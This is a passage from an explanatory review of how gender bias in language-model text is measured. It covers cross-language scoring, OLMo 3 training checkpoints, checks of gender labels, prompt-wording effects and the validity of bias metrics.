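To score them, the researchers compiled lists of words associated with men and with women, put the words into short sentences such as "This is ...", and turned each sentence into a vector. The average of the male vectors, m, and the average of the female ones, f, served as reference points. A sentence s in a generated text then scored

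bias(s) = cos(s, m) − cos(s, f)

where cos is the cosine similarity between two vectors. A positive score means that the sentence is closer to the male reference. If the similarities were 0.42 and 0.40, for example, the score would be 0.02, which is close to the typical score for most of the models.

Each text received the score of its most extreme sentence. If the two most extreme sentences scored 0.030 and −0.031, the text would count as female-leaning, and a tiny change to either score could reverse the result. Using the average sentence score instead gave the same direction for 87.2% of texts.

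This table shows the share of texts that leaned male:

| Model | English, baseline | English, with personality | Hindi, baseline | Hindi, with personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 57% | 65% | 77% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56% | 69% | 60% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 63% | 59% | 64% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 55% | 56% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 33% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 39% | 51% | 46% | 59% |

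Kumar and colleagues report that the traits shifted the scores in the same directions in both languages, but less in Hindi. Machiavellianism and psychopathy moved texts towards the male reference, while openness and emotionality moved them towards the female one. The direction is uncertain for agreeableness and honesty-humility, because the paper reports a shift towards the male reference but the thesis reports that both traits weaken male-stereotyped language.

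The table gives only weak support for a smaller effect in Hindi. Adding a personality raised the male-leaning share by an average of 9.2 points in English and 5.9 in Hindi, but the increase was larger in Hindi for three of the six models. Without Gemma, the averages are 6.8 points in English and 6.6 in Hindi. Each baseline contains only about 150 texts, so its percentage could easily be off by eight points.

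Three annotators compared 50 pairs of texts in each language. By majority vote, the text with a personality was the more stereotyped one in 66% of the English pairs and 72% of the Hindi pairs. These results don't support a smaller effect of personality in Hindi, but the difference is only three pairs, too few to show a larger one.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that models rely less on stereotyped words to convey the worker's gender in Hindi because the verbs already mark it. Another possible explanation is that verb endings affect the score. The Hindi word lists contain verbs with gendered endings, including "gaya" ("went", for a man) on the male list and "gai" ("went", for a woman) on the female one. Such an ending could move a sentence towards one reference point, even though going somewhere isn't a stereotype of either gender. Researchers could check this by changing only the endings in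 a Hindi text and scoring it again.

The lists also differ between the languages. Kumar and colleagues describe the Hindi words as translations of the English ones, refined with native speakers, which would make the scores easier to compare. But the published Hindi lists include mathematics, hammers and cricket bats for men and kitchens and saris for women, none of which are on the English lists. The English male list includes "duke" and "excommunicate".

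### Comparing results between languages

The share of masculine forms in one language isn't comparable with the share of male characters in another. Suppose a model writes 100 English stories about engineers, with 50 women, 30 men and 20 engineers of unstated gender. In a French translation, those 20 would probably become "ingénieur", the masculine form. A program that counts every masculine form as a man would then report 50 men instead of 30 for the same stories. A fairer count would put characters in a separate category if a masculine form is the only indication of their gender.

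Differences measured within each language are safer to compare across languages. If a study changes the same detail in a French prompt and an Italian one, it can measure each effect against that language's own baseline and then compare the two effects. The prompts still have to be equally natural, unlike English "they" and Italian "avvocat*", which replaces the gendered ending with an asterisk.

The use of masculine forms as the default varies from job to job, so a ranking of occupations based on job titles could partly reflect which jobs have a common feminine form. A default that affected every job equally would leave the order unchanged. In French, however, "journaliste" has the same form for women and men, while "ingénieur" has a separate feminine form, "ingénieure".

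Grammar has less effect on what characters talk about or do. Zhao and colleagues could compare how often women discussed appearance in six languages because a reader can recognise the topic in any of them. But the same topic may not reflect the same stereotype everywhere. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages and found that harmful stereotypes were usually specific to one language or shared within a cultural region. A list of stereotypes translated from English would miss many of these. Separate lists by local speakers would catch more, but one language could then score higher only because its list was more thorough.

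## One model followed through its training

To find out when in training a model begins to write so many female protagonists, Gadhia and colleagues collected stories about workers from four checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3: the base model and the model after each of its three stages of post-training. When the prompt left gender open, the odds of a female protagonist more than doubled after the first stage and had roughly tripled by the last. Workers in male-dominated jobs were still the least likely to be women.

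### What each stage does

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the good answer paired with each request. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.15 million requests for this stage, covering chat, maths, code, safety and other subjects. Other models wrote many of the answers. For example, the developers replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

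Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In many of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. Nobody judged the answers themselves. If the large model writes about female engineers more often than the small one, this stage could accidentally push OLMo 3 in the same direction. Gadhia and colleagues didn't count the genders in these pairs.

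In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers. A program checks them, for instance by running the code or comparing a maths answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful answers more likely. OLMo 3's developers also included general chat, where a program can't check answers in this way. Training on maths problems doesn't reward a model for writing about women, so any effect this stage has on protagonists is probably a side effect.

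### The 19,200 narratives

The 15 workers were an artist, author, carpenter, chef, doctor, engineer, entrepreneur, gardener, mechanic, nurse, professor, programmer, scientist, secretary and teacher. Each prompt stated the person's occupation and whether they had attended university. It asked for up to 300 words about the person's skills, background, hopes, daily life and difficulties.

The experiment tested four checkpoints at four temperatures (0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0). Sixty prompts stated a gender, covering two genders and two levels of education, and each checkpoint answered each of these prompts ten times at each temperature. Another 30 prompts left gender unstated, and each checkpoint answered these 20 times at each temperature. Each set of prompts produced 9,600 narratives.

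The prompts that left gender unstated also included an instruction to fill in missing details, "for example: name, gender, ethnicity". The experiment therefore measures which gender a model chooses when told to choose one. It is poor evidence of how often OLMo 3 would leave a worker's gender unstated without that instruction, as the models in the animal study often did.

Pronoun counts would have missed many first-person narratives, so the researchers used a language model, Flan-T5-XL, to label gender. When the prompt stated a gender, the label matched it for 90.5% of narratives, was "none" for 4.0%, and was the other gender for 5.5%.

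Some of these mismatches may be OLMo 3's mistakes, since a model asked for a female mechanic can still write about a man. If they were all the judge's mistakes, and equally common in both directions, a job with 95% women would appear to have about 90%. Such errors would make the differences between jobs and checkpoints look smaller than they are. They could create a false difference between checkpoints only if the judge made more mistakes on one checkpoint's narratives than on another's.

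### The odds of a female protagonist

To separate the effect of training from the effects of occupation, education and temperature, Gadhia and colleagues used logistic regression. If p is the chance that a protagonist is a woman, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the regression is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α₀ + α(stage) + α(occupation) + α(university) + α(temperature)

Each stage's α is added to the logarithm of the odds, so e^α is the stage's odds ratio, the stage's odds divided by the base model's. The regression leaves out narratives that the judge labelled "none".

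| Checkpoint | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | A 5% chance becomes | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 11% | 70% |
| After preference optimisation | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 13% | 73% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 14% | 76% |

A 50% chance means odds of 1. Multiplying by 3.14 gives odds of 3.14, or a chance of 3.14/4.14, which is about 76%. A 5% chance means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 3.14 gives 0.165, or a chance of 0.165/1.165, which is about 14%.

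Most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning. The later increases were much smaller, and the study tested each checkpoint only against the base model, not against the one before it. The intervals are also wide, so the evidence that preference optimisation and reinforcement learning each added to the rise is weak.

The largest step also coincides with a change of prompt. The base model was given an opening to continue, while the later checkpoints were given an ordinary request. Some of the doubling could come from this difference in wording. The three post-trained checkpoints shared a prompt, and the odds grew by a factor of only 1.36 between the first and last of them, enough to raise 50% to 58%. Testing the post-trained checkpoints on the base model's prompt as well would show how much the wording matters.

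*Monocultural Biases* (2026), another study of OLMo checkpoints, also found its largest change at the fine-tuning stage. In a hiring task, age bias became clearly worse after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the two later stages. The study also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single model.

Temperature had almost as large an effect as training. Each increase of one standard deviation, about 0.3, multiplied the odds of a woman by 0.71. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 would therefore multiply the odds by about 0.39, enough to cancel the effect of supervised fine-tuning. At a low temperature, a model chooses the likelier gender more often, and for many of these jobs that was probably a woman. For carpenters, a low temperature should make a woman less likely, but the regression fits a single temperature effect to all 15 jobs.

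University education roughly doubled the odds that the person described was a woman (odds ratio 2.03), so an engineer with a degree was more likely to be a woman than an engineer without one.

### The jobs that stayed male

Occupation mattered more than any stage of training. The regression compares every job with artists, and the odds ratios run from 8.21 for secretaries down to 0.006 for carpenters. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the base model's artists are women. The published odds ratios would then give these shares of women:

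| Occupation | Odds ratio against artists | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 7.40 | 97% | 99% |
| Doctor | 1.10 | 81% | 93% |
| Artist | 1 | 80% | 93% |
| Engineer | 0.23 | 48% | 74% |
| Programmer | 0.14 | 36% | 64% |
| Mechanic | 0.016 | 6% | 17% |
| Carpenter | 0.006 | 2% | 7% |

Post-training triples the odds that a character is a woman in every row, but the share of women rises by 26 points for engineers and by 5 for carpenters. The gap between those two jobs grows from 46 points to 67. A model can therefore write many more women overall while its manual jobs stand out more, because fewer of its other jobs are still done mostly by men.

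Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the base model's occupational stereotypes persist. The regression can't test this, because it gives each stage the same effect on every job and so keeps the jobs in the same order. If engineers had overtaken teachers during post-training, the regression would not have shown it. The researchers also plotted each job's share separately at each checkpoint, which is better evidence, and the male-dominated jobs remained the lowest. They didn't calculate a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, so it is less clear how stable the middle of the ranking was.

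Compared with US labour figures, the models overrepresented women in all but the most male-dominated jobs, and the surplus grew at each stage of training. The choice of occupations may exaggerate this. The researchers began with 284 job titles and kept the 84 that were real jobs and appeared at least 500 times in the fine-tuning data. They chose their 15 from across the range of labour figures, but also used a preliminary test of the base model to include jobs that are mostly male in reality and mostly female in its output. The risk of exaggeration is limited, because the base model already overrepresented women in nearly all 84 jobs.

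Some of the labour categories are also a loose match. The one for "gardener" covers landscaping and groundskeeping workers, and the one for "entrepreneur" covers managers who fit no other category.

### How the narratives describe women and men

The gender-stated narratives show whether post-training changes the way OLMo 3 writes about women and men. Gadhia and colleagues measured this with several scores.

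Semantic diversity is the variety of content among answers to the same prompt. Software turns each narrative into a vector, and for N narratives

semantic diversity = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(i, j))

where the sum runs over every pair of narratives i and j. If three narratives have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their semantic diversity is the average of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, or 0.2. A low score for women would mean that the model keeps telling much the same story about them.

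The researchers used Self-BLEU to measure lexical diversity, the variety of wording. Self-BLEU reflects how many sequences of two to five words in one narrative also occur in the others. A lower score means more varied wording.

For sentiment, a classifier labels each sentence +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, and the narrative's score is the average. Nine positive sentences out of twelve would give 0.5. Regard is the impression a text gives of the person in it, which can differ from the sentiment. "He was delighted to get away with a fine" is positive in sentiment but presents the man badly. Another classifier estimates how likely each sentence is to show positive regard and how likely it is to show negative regard. The regard score is the average positive estimate minus the average negative estimate.

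Gadhia and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to each score. For one stage of training, it amounts to

score = β₀ + β₁F + β₂S + β₃FS + other effects

F is 1 if the prompt asks for a woman, and S is 1 if the narratives come from the post-trained checkpoint. In the base model, the difference between women and men is β₁. After post-training it is β₁ + β₃, so β₃ measures how much post-training changed the difference. The other effects are occupation, education and temperature.

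The clearest result concerned semantic diversity. These figures are in standard deviations, and the last column follows from the published coefficients:

| Checkpoint | Change for men | Change for women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | | | +0.23 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.99 | +0.27 | −0.50 |
| After preference optimisation | +0.69 | +0.03 | −0.44 |
| After reinforcement learning | +0.84 | +0.13 | −0.49 |

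The narratives about men became much more varied at every checkpoint. Those about women became slightly more varied after supervised fine-tuning, but the increases at the last two checkpoints were too small to distinguish from zero. The base model's narratives were more varied for women than for men, but after post-training they were more varied for men.

The reversal didn't occur when the model chose the gender itself. In those narratives, supervised fine-tuning increased semantic diversity by 0.91 for women and 0.54 for men. When a prompt specifies that a mechanic is a woman, a post-trained model may return to the same theme, such as overcoming prejudice, as GPT-3.5 did in its biography of a female surgeon. Gadhia and colleagues didn't examine the themes, so this is only a possible explanation.

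Post-training made narratives less positive when the prompt stated a gender. By the last stage, sentiment had fallen by 1.23 standard deviations for women and 1.63 for men. Regard had fallen by 1.40 for women and 1.57 for men, a difference that isn't statistically significant. These drops may occur because the prompt asks for difficulties as well as strengths, and the post-trained model follows that part of the request more reliably. When the model chose the gender, sentiment had fallen further for women than for men by the last stage. Whether post-training appears to make OLMo 3's narratives more favorable to women relative to men therefore depends on whether the prompt states a gender.

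Gender affected regard less than occupation or education did. The base model's regard was 0.20 standard deviations higher for women than for men. University education raised regard by 0.54, and teachers scored 2.15 above mechanics. These units express differences relative to the spread of scores in the experiment, so we can't tell from them whether a reader would notice any of the differences.

### Searching the fine-tuning data

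OLMo 3's developers publish its training data, so Gadhia and colleagues could check whether the fine-tuning examples mentioned women more often than men. They found 2,412,130 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs", which is 7.7% more than the 2,239,724 male words.

A surplus of this size means 1.077 female words for every male one. If the surplus multiplied the odds of a female protagonist by the same factor, a 50% chance would become 52%. The observed odds ratio of 2.31 would raise that chance to 70%. The count is also imprecise, because words such as "miss" and "pop" have other meanings.

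The researchers next used a classifier to label the gender of workers mentioned in the data. In most occupations, including most of the 15 in the experiment, these workers were predominantly male. A model that copied these associations would write about fewer women after fine-tuning, not more.

These counts make simple copying unlikely, but the fine-tuning data could still be the cause. The classifier processed only the users' messages, whereas fine-tuning normally trains a model to write the answers. If users ask about male engineers and the answers contain invented female ones, the audit would miss the most relevant examples.

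An average over the whole dataset can also hide what happens in stories, because about 60% of the requests involve maths, code, puzzles, other reasoning tasks or software tool use. A few thousand narratives with female protagonists could teach a model this habit, as may have happened with Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse keepers, without changing the total number of female words much.

The audit also covered only part of the fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they trained this version of OLMo 3 starting from a model already fine-tuned on a different dataset, which contained long written-out reasoning. The step from the base model to the next checkpoint therefore includes two rounds of fine-tuning, and Gadhia and colleagues searched the data from only the second.

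Another possibility is that OLMo 3 learned to write female protagonists from the GPT-4.1 answers in its fine-tuning data, if GPT-4.1 tends to write them as several earlier OpenAI models did. Researchers could test this by removing those answers that contain stories about workers, repeating the fine-tuning and counting the protagonists again.

### From the pretraining text to the model

Thaler and colleagues studied an earlier stage, the pretraining text of the older OLMo 7B. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted female and male words in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. Homemakers had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

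The researchers then subtracted each occupation's female share in this text from its share in the models' responses. These are the average differences in percentage points:

| Occupations | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
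| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |

The base model's shares closely followed those in its training text, but with fewer women. Thaler and colleagues call this amplification of the bias in the data. Part of the difference may come from how they counted. In the training text, a sentence such as "The nurse told him to rest" adds a male word to the total for nurses, but they discarded any model response that mentioned both genders. Mixed sentences pull the training text's figures towards 50%, and since most jobs leaned male, this alone could make the base model seem to write fewer women than its data contained.

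The increases after fine-tuning are too large for this problem to explain, although here too the base model received a different kind of prompt. The rise was greatest in the sciences and much smaller in construction and repair, so the extra women appeared mostly in jobs outside manual work. The supervised fine-tuning examples were 61% male, more balanced than the pretraining text, so they could have moved the model towards an even split but not towards a majority of women.

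Unlike this base model, OLMo 3's already wrote more women than men, possibly because its developers added instructions and worked-out reasoning to the last part of base training to prepare the model for post-training. The checkpoint that Gadhia and colleagues call the base model had therefore already learned from some text like that used in post-training. If that text favours female protagonists, comparing this checkpoint with the post-trained model understates how much such data changed the model.

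### When the associations form

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures stereotypes at more than 780 checkpoints, mostly of OLMo 2 and an older family called Pythia. It uses pairs of sentences about the same person or group, one of which fits a stereotype. An invented example is "The girl was gentle" and "The girl was fierce". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

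In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose sharply during the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, including through post-training. The models tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the pretraining text. This relationship also emerged very early, while the models were still learning to write fluent English.

This is compatible with a tripling of the odds of a female protagonist, because the two studies measure different things. Both sentences in a pair are about the same girl, so a model can start writing about girls more often without becoming any more or less likely to call a girl "gentle". Post-training can therefore raise the share of women in stories while leaving the associations with women almost unchanged. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers have to intervene during pretraining to remove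 bias effectively. Their evidence supports this for associations between words, but the share of women in stories can still change during post-training.

The study also compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text, which gives better evidence about causes than a word count. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests. For race, the same change improved one score and worsened the other, so removing a source is not a dependable way to reduce every kind of bias.

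Chance during training also affects stereotype scores. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a small Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the model's starting values and the order of its training text. The overall scores were similar, but on one test the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points. Gadhia and colleagues studied one training run of one small model, so another run on the same data could produce an odds ratio well above or below 3.14.

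## How the measures are validated

The odds ratio of 3.14 for OLMo 3 depends on the gender labels that Flan-T5-XL assigned to the narratives and on the wording of the prompts. Calling the result a stereotype also requires a judgment about what the model should have written.

### Small errors and rare groups

About 2.2% of the animals in the stories that Finkley and colleagues collected were female. Suppose a program labels 10,000 stories, of which 220 have female protagonists and 9,780 have male ones, and that it is right 94% of the time for either gender. It will correctly label 207 of the female protagonists, but it will also label 587 of the male ones female. It will therefore report 794 female protagonists, or 7.9%, about three quarters of whom are actually male.

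The errors skew the result so much because there are so many male protagonists to mislabel. If half of the protagonists were female, the errors in the two directions would cancel out and the program would correctly report 50%.

Researchers can correct for this if they know the program's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of female protagonists that the program labels female, and specificity is the share of all other protagonists that it labels as something else. If p is the true share of female protagonists and q is the reported share,

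q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, p is (0.0794 + 0.94 − 1)/(0.94 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.0194/0.88, or 2.2%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction needs a very precise estimate of specificity. Suppose the researchers read 200 stories about male protagonists and find that the program got 12 wrong. Their estimate is 94%, but the true figure could easily be from 91% to 97%. The corrected share of female protagonists would be 5.4% if specificity were 97%, but an impossible −1.2% if it were 91%. Estimating specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 8,700 hand-labelled stories. Reading every story that the program labelled female is usually easier, and in the animal study would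 mean reading 513 stories.

Classification errors distort comparisons between occupations less. If the error rates are the same for every occupation, each gap shrinks by the same factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, and the ranking of occupations stays the same. If both rates are 94%, a real gap of 50 points between two occupations appears as 44 points.

This no longer holds if the errors depend on the job. Suppose 20% of nurses and 20% of mechanics in a model's stories are women, but the model judge is influenced by stereotypes. It labels 10% of male nurses female and only 2% of female nurses male. For mechanics, it labels 10% of women male and only 2% of men female. The study would report that 28% of nurses and 20% of mechanics are women, although the true shares are equal. With equal numbers of stories about each job, the judge's overall accuracy would still be 94%.

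### How the studies checked their labels

These are the checks from five of the studies that assigned a gender to each text:

| Study | Source of the label | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner | Pronoun counts | A person's reading of 90 stories | No errors |
| Chen and colleagues | Software that classifies names | Hand labels for 3,000 stories | 98.77% correct |
| Finkley and colleagues | Coreference software | Hand labels for 200 stories, 50 per label | Average F1 of 0.95, but only 80% of "feminine" labels correct |
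| Mickel and colleagues | Counts of gendered words | The gender stated in the prompt | Over 99.6% correct |
| Gadhia and colleagues | Flan-T5-XL as model judge | The gender stated in the prompt | 90.5% matched |

These results are hard to compare. Checking labels against the gender in the prompt is an easier test than labelling texts from gender-unstated prompts, and it also counts the model's own mistakes as label errors. Reading the stories avoids both problems, but a small sample can miss errors. Even if the true error rate were about 3%, a sample of 90 stories could contain no errors.

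An overall accuracy figure doesn't show how well a tool handles rare cases. Suppose that 2% of the carpenters in a model's stories are women and that Chen and colleagues' software is right 98.77% of the time for either gender. It would label 3.2% of the carpenters as women, more than one and a half times the true share.

Finkley and colleagues reported results for each label, which is much more useful because software with a high specificity can still get many of its feminine labels wrong. In their sample, one in five feminine labels was wrong. If that rate holds for all 513 feminine labels, the software mislabelled about 103 of the roughly 23,400 animals that weren't female as feminine, which is a specificity of 99.6%.

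The figure for recall (also called sensitivity) is less certain. The software found every female animal in the sample, but the sample contained equal numbers of stories with each label, unlike the full collection. None of the 50 stories labelled masculine had a female protagonist. That result would still be plausible if nearly 6% of all 9,673 masculine labels were wrong and the software had missed more than 500 female animals. An error rate that high is unlikely, because the software would have to link "he" to an animal that the story calls "she", but 50 stories are too few to rule it out.

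People may also notice things that a simple automatic test can't detect. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) studies misgendering, here meaning the use of the wrong pronouns for people after a text has given the right ones. An existing test checks the first pronoun in a model's continuation and assumes that it refers to the person in question. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations to evaluate this test. They agreed with each other on the pronouns in 96% of the texts both had read, but the test agreed with them less often for many of the models.

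Sometimes the first pronoun referred to someone else, or the mistake came later in the text. Models also often avoided pronouns by repeating a name or job title. In other cases, they added gendered words that the rule doesn't count. For example, after a sentence stating that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him/his", some models wrote that Elizabeth was a girl.

### When the wording changes the answer

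Even if every label is correct, a study measures how a model responds to a particular prompt. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) tested whether models choose different pronouns when a prompt looks more like a test of gender bias.

Their prompts described a person with a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and they recorded which pronoun the model favoured. They varied two things independently: whether the prompt contained an instruction, and whether it mentioned gender. In one task, the model had to say what an attribute brought to mind:

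| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of gender | An unfinished sentence about the "word" that comes to mind | A question asking for the "word" |
| Gender mentioned | An unfinished sentence about the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind | A question asking for the "gendered pronoun" |

In the other three tasks, the models continued a description, chose a word from a list, or chose one of several sentences. Only 11 of the 16 combinations of task and version were possible, partly because a model can't choose from a list without an instruction to do so.

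The six models were instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3-small, Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all of which are old by the standards of December 2026. Gao and Kreiss calculated the probability of "he", "she" and "they" for each prompt, counting forms such as "him" and "his" as "he". For two versions of a prompt, the distance between the results is

distance = ½ × Σ |P₁(g) − P₂(g)|

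where the sum runs over the three pronouns g, and P₁ and P₂ are their probabilities under the two versions. Suppose that the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" are 60%, 30% and 10% without a mention of gender, and 30%, 25% and 45% with one. The differences are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.35. Half of their sum is 0.35, which means that 35% of the probability has moved from one pronoun to another. The distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two versions have no pronouns in common.

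For most models, the average distance was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, with average distances of around 0.6. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, where mentioning gender had little effect and adding an instruction had more.

Gao and Kreiss interpret a distance of 0.5 as a change of pronoun in roughly half of the cases. But the distance measures how much probability shifts between pronouns, not how often the most likely pronoun changes. If "he" fell from 75% to 25% for every attribute and "they" rose by the same amount, the distance would be 0.5, but the most likely pronoun would change in every case.

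The shift was mostly away from "he" and towards "they", while the results for "she" varied between models. "They" seemed to be gender-neutral in these outputs, since only 1.5% of the continuations that began with it later stated a gender, such as by describing someone as "likely female".

Some of this shift may come from the prompts themselves. In the published list of prompts, the multiple-choice version that doesn't mention gender offers "He" and "She" but not "They", while the version that mentions gender offers "He" and "They" but not "She". If the experiment used these exact options, "they" had an unfair advantage in the second version. In the association task, changing "word" to "gendered pronoun" also changes what the model has to produce. The experiment has no pair of prompts that differ only in some irrelevant way, so it can't separate the effect of mentioning gender from the effect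 of rewording in general. But the shift towards "they" appeared in all six models, which random sensitivity to wording wouldn't explain.

#### Probabilities and forced choices

The size of the effect also depended on how the researchers measured it. As well as calculating probabilities, they had each model answer every prompt ten times and counted the pronouns it chose. The counts usually shifted more than the probabilities. For example, if "he" falls from 55% to 45% and "they" rises from 45% to 55%, the distance between the probabilities is only 0.1. But a model that always picks the most likely pronoun would switch from "he" every time to "they" every time, a distance of 1.

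The comparison covers only three of the tasks. The researchers excluded any combination of model, task and prompt version in which more than 60% of the answers contained no pronoun, and this left too little of the association task to include.

Probabilities are better for detecting small changes in a model, but counting the pronouns in its output is closer to what a user sees. Counting is also usually the only option for a whole story, where a name, a pronoun or a word such as "mother" can indicate the protagonist's gender.

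#### Do the models know that it is a test?

Gao and Kreiss also made small changes to two earlier tests of gender bias. In one, a model has to choose between women and men, for example when saying which group prefers a certain subject. When they put the words "Gender Bias Test:" at the start, the bias score of Flan-T5-XXL fell from 0.80 to 0.19 on one set of questions. The score of Flan-T5-large went from 0.42 to −0.10, which means the measured bias changed direction.

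Gao and Kreiss think the models' answers may reflect their training data. Bias tests are widely available online and probably appear in that data. If "they" is more common in such texts, a model may favour it in similar prompts without representing the situation as a test. Gao and Kreiss compare this to image software that learned to identify birds partly by whether the background was land or water. Because they find this explanation simpler, they don't conclude that the models guessed the purpose of the test and adjusted their answers, as people in psychology experiments sometimes do.

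These prompts were very short, and none of them asked for a story. A shift of 0.5 in the pronoun that follows a sentence about a moustache doesn't mean that half of a model's protagonists would change gender if a story prompt were reworded.

But prompts for longer texts also differ in whether they mention gender. Gadhia and colleagues mention it in their prompts, while the animal study does not. Researchers could test whether this matters by adding the word "gender" to half of the prompts in an otherwise identical experiment.

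Gao and Kreiss recommend using many different prompts and reporting the range of results. Adding prompts can improve an estimate more than generating extra stories. Suppose women appear in about half of a model's stories, but the share varies between equally reasonable prompt wordings with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 1,000 stories from one prompt, the error from random sampling is about 1.6 points, but the total error is still about 10. With 100 stories from each of ten prompts, the total error falls to about 3.5 points.

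### From a number to a claim about stereotypes

A study could have perfect labels and stable results and still not measure stereotyping. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use ideas from the social sciences to separate a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number.

One example is American healthcare software that selects patients for extra help. The construct is how much care patients need, but many of these systems predict how much their care will cost. Black patients tend to have less access to care, so their care costs less than that of white patients with similar needs. In one system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Even perfectly accurate cost predictions would be a poor measure of need.

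Jacobs and Wallach also separate reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs. They describe a teacher in New York whose official effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, although the quality of teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. A measure is valid to the extent that it captures the construct it is meant to measure.

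*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this framework to model judges and notes that errors can be random or systematic. Labelling more stories reduces the effect of random errors, but not of systematic ones. For example, a judge that always labels a doctor of unstated gender as a man is perfectly reliable but wrong in every such case.

Another question is whether a measure covers everything relevant to the construct, which Jacobs and Wallach call content validity. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, used three measures that can give very different results for the same stories. For each occupation, let m be the share of male protagonists and f the share of female ones. Let s be the share whose gender matches the majority of real workers in that job, and a the share whose gender doesn't. The measures, averaged over all occupations, are:

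- distance from parity: |m − f|
- skew: m − f
- stereotype: s − a

Here are the results for four invented models, if half of the jobs have mostly female workers and the other half mostly male ones:

| Model's protagonists | Distance from parity | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half women and half men in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only women in every job | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Only the majority gender in every job | 1 | 0 | 1 |
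| Only the minority gender in every job | 1 | 0 | −1 |

By the stereotype score alone, the first two models are equally unbiased, although one of them never writes about men. Skew misses stereotyping, because it is zero for a model that follows the stereotype in every job. None of the three measures covers how the stories describe women and men, or who rescues whom.

Researchers also need to say what they consider harmful. A 2020 review by Blodgett and colleagues, cited by Lum and colleagues, found that papers on bias in language software gave many different reasons for their work, often briefly or vaguely. Without a clear reason, it is hard to judge which of the three measures a study should use.

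### Labour statistics, stereotype ratings or parity

The right reference distribution also depends on what the researchers consider harmful. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many debates about how to calculate fairness are really debates about values, and that people should discuss them as such.

A reference can also be a poor measure of what it stands for. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of students who wrote with the help of a language model, an occupation counts as stereotypically female if at least 60% of its American workers are women, and as stereotypically male if at least 60% are men. This rule is clear and easy to repeat, but stereotypes are beliefs, which labour statistics don't record. A profession may have become fairly evenly mixed while most people still picture a man. The cut-off also puts a job with 59% women in a different category from one with 60%.

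Stereotype ratings avoid this problem, but those that Chen and colleagues used date from 2003 and may no longer match what people think.

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) uses parity instead. It tests whether models assign different emotions to women and men in image captions, and defines a model as unbiased if it assigns each emotion equally often to both. One reason it gives is that no objective figure exists for how often women and men feel each emotion. Parity works well in this test because the captions differ only in gender, so any gap must come from the model. Parity is harder to defend for stories about nurses or carpenters whose gender isn't stated, because real figures exist for the share of women and men in those jobs.

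In the full results for Chen and colleagues' ten models, using the stereotype ratings instead of the labour figures as the reference lowers every model's averaged male proportion deviation by the same 5.4 points. The shift is identical because each model's own average stays the same and only the reference's average changes. The choice of reference therefore affects how far from it the models seem to be, but not which model has the highest or lowest share of men.

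Kendall's tau doesn't have this property. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both have a tau of 0.54 with the labour statistics. GPT-4o has a tau of 0.57 with the stereotype ratings, and Gemini has 0.64. The two models therefore seem equally close to the real workforce, but Gemini's ranking of jobs is closer to popular belief than GPT-4o's is.

### Whether different measures agree

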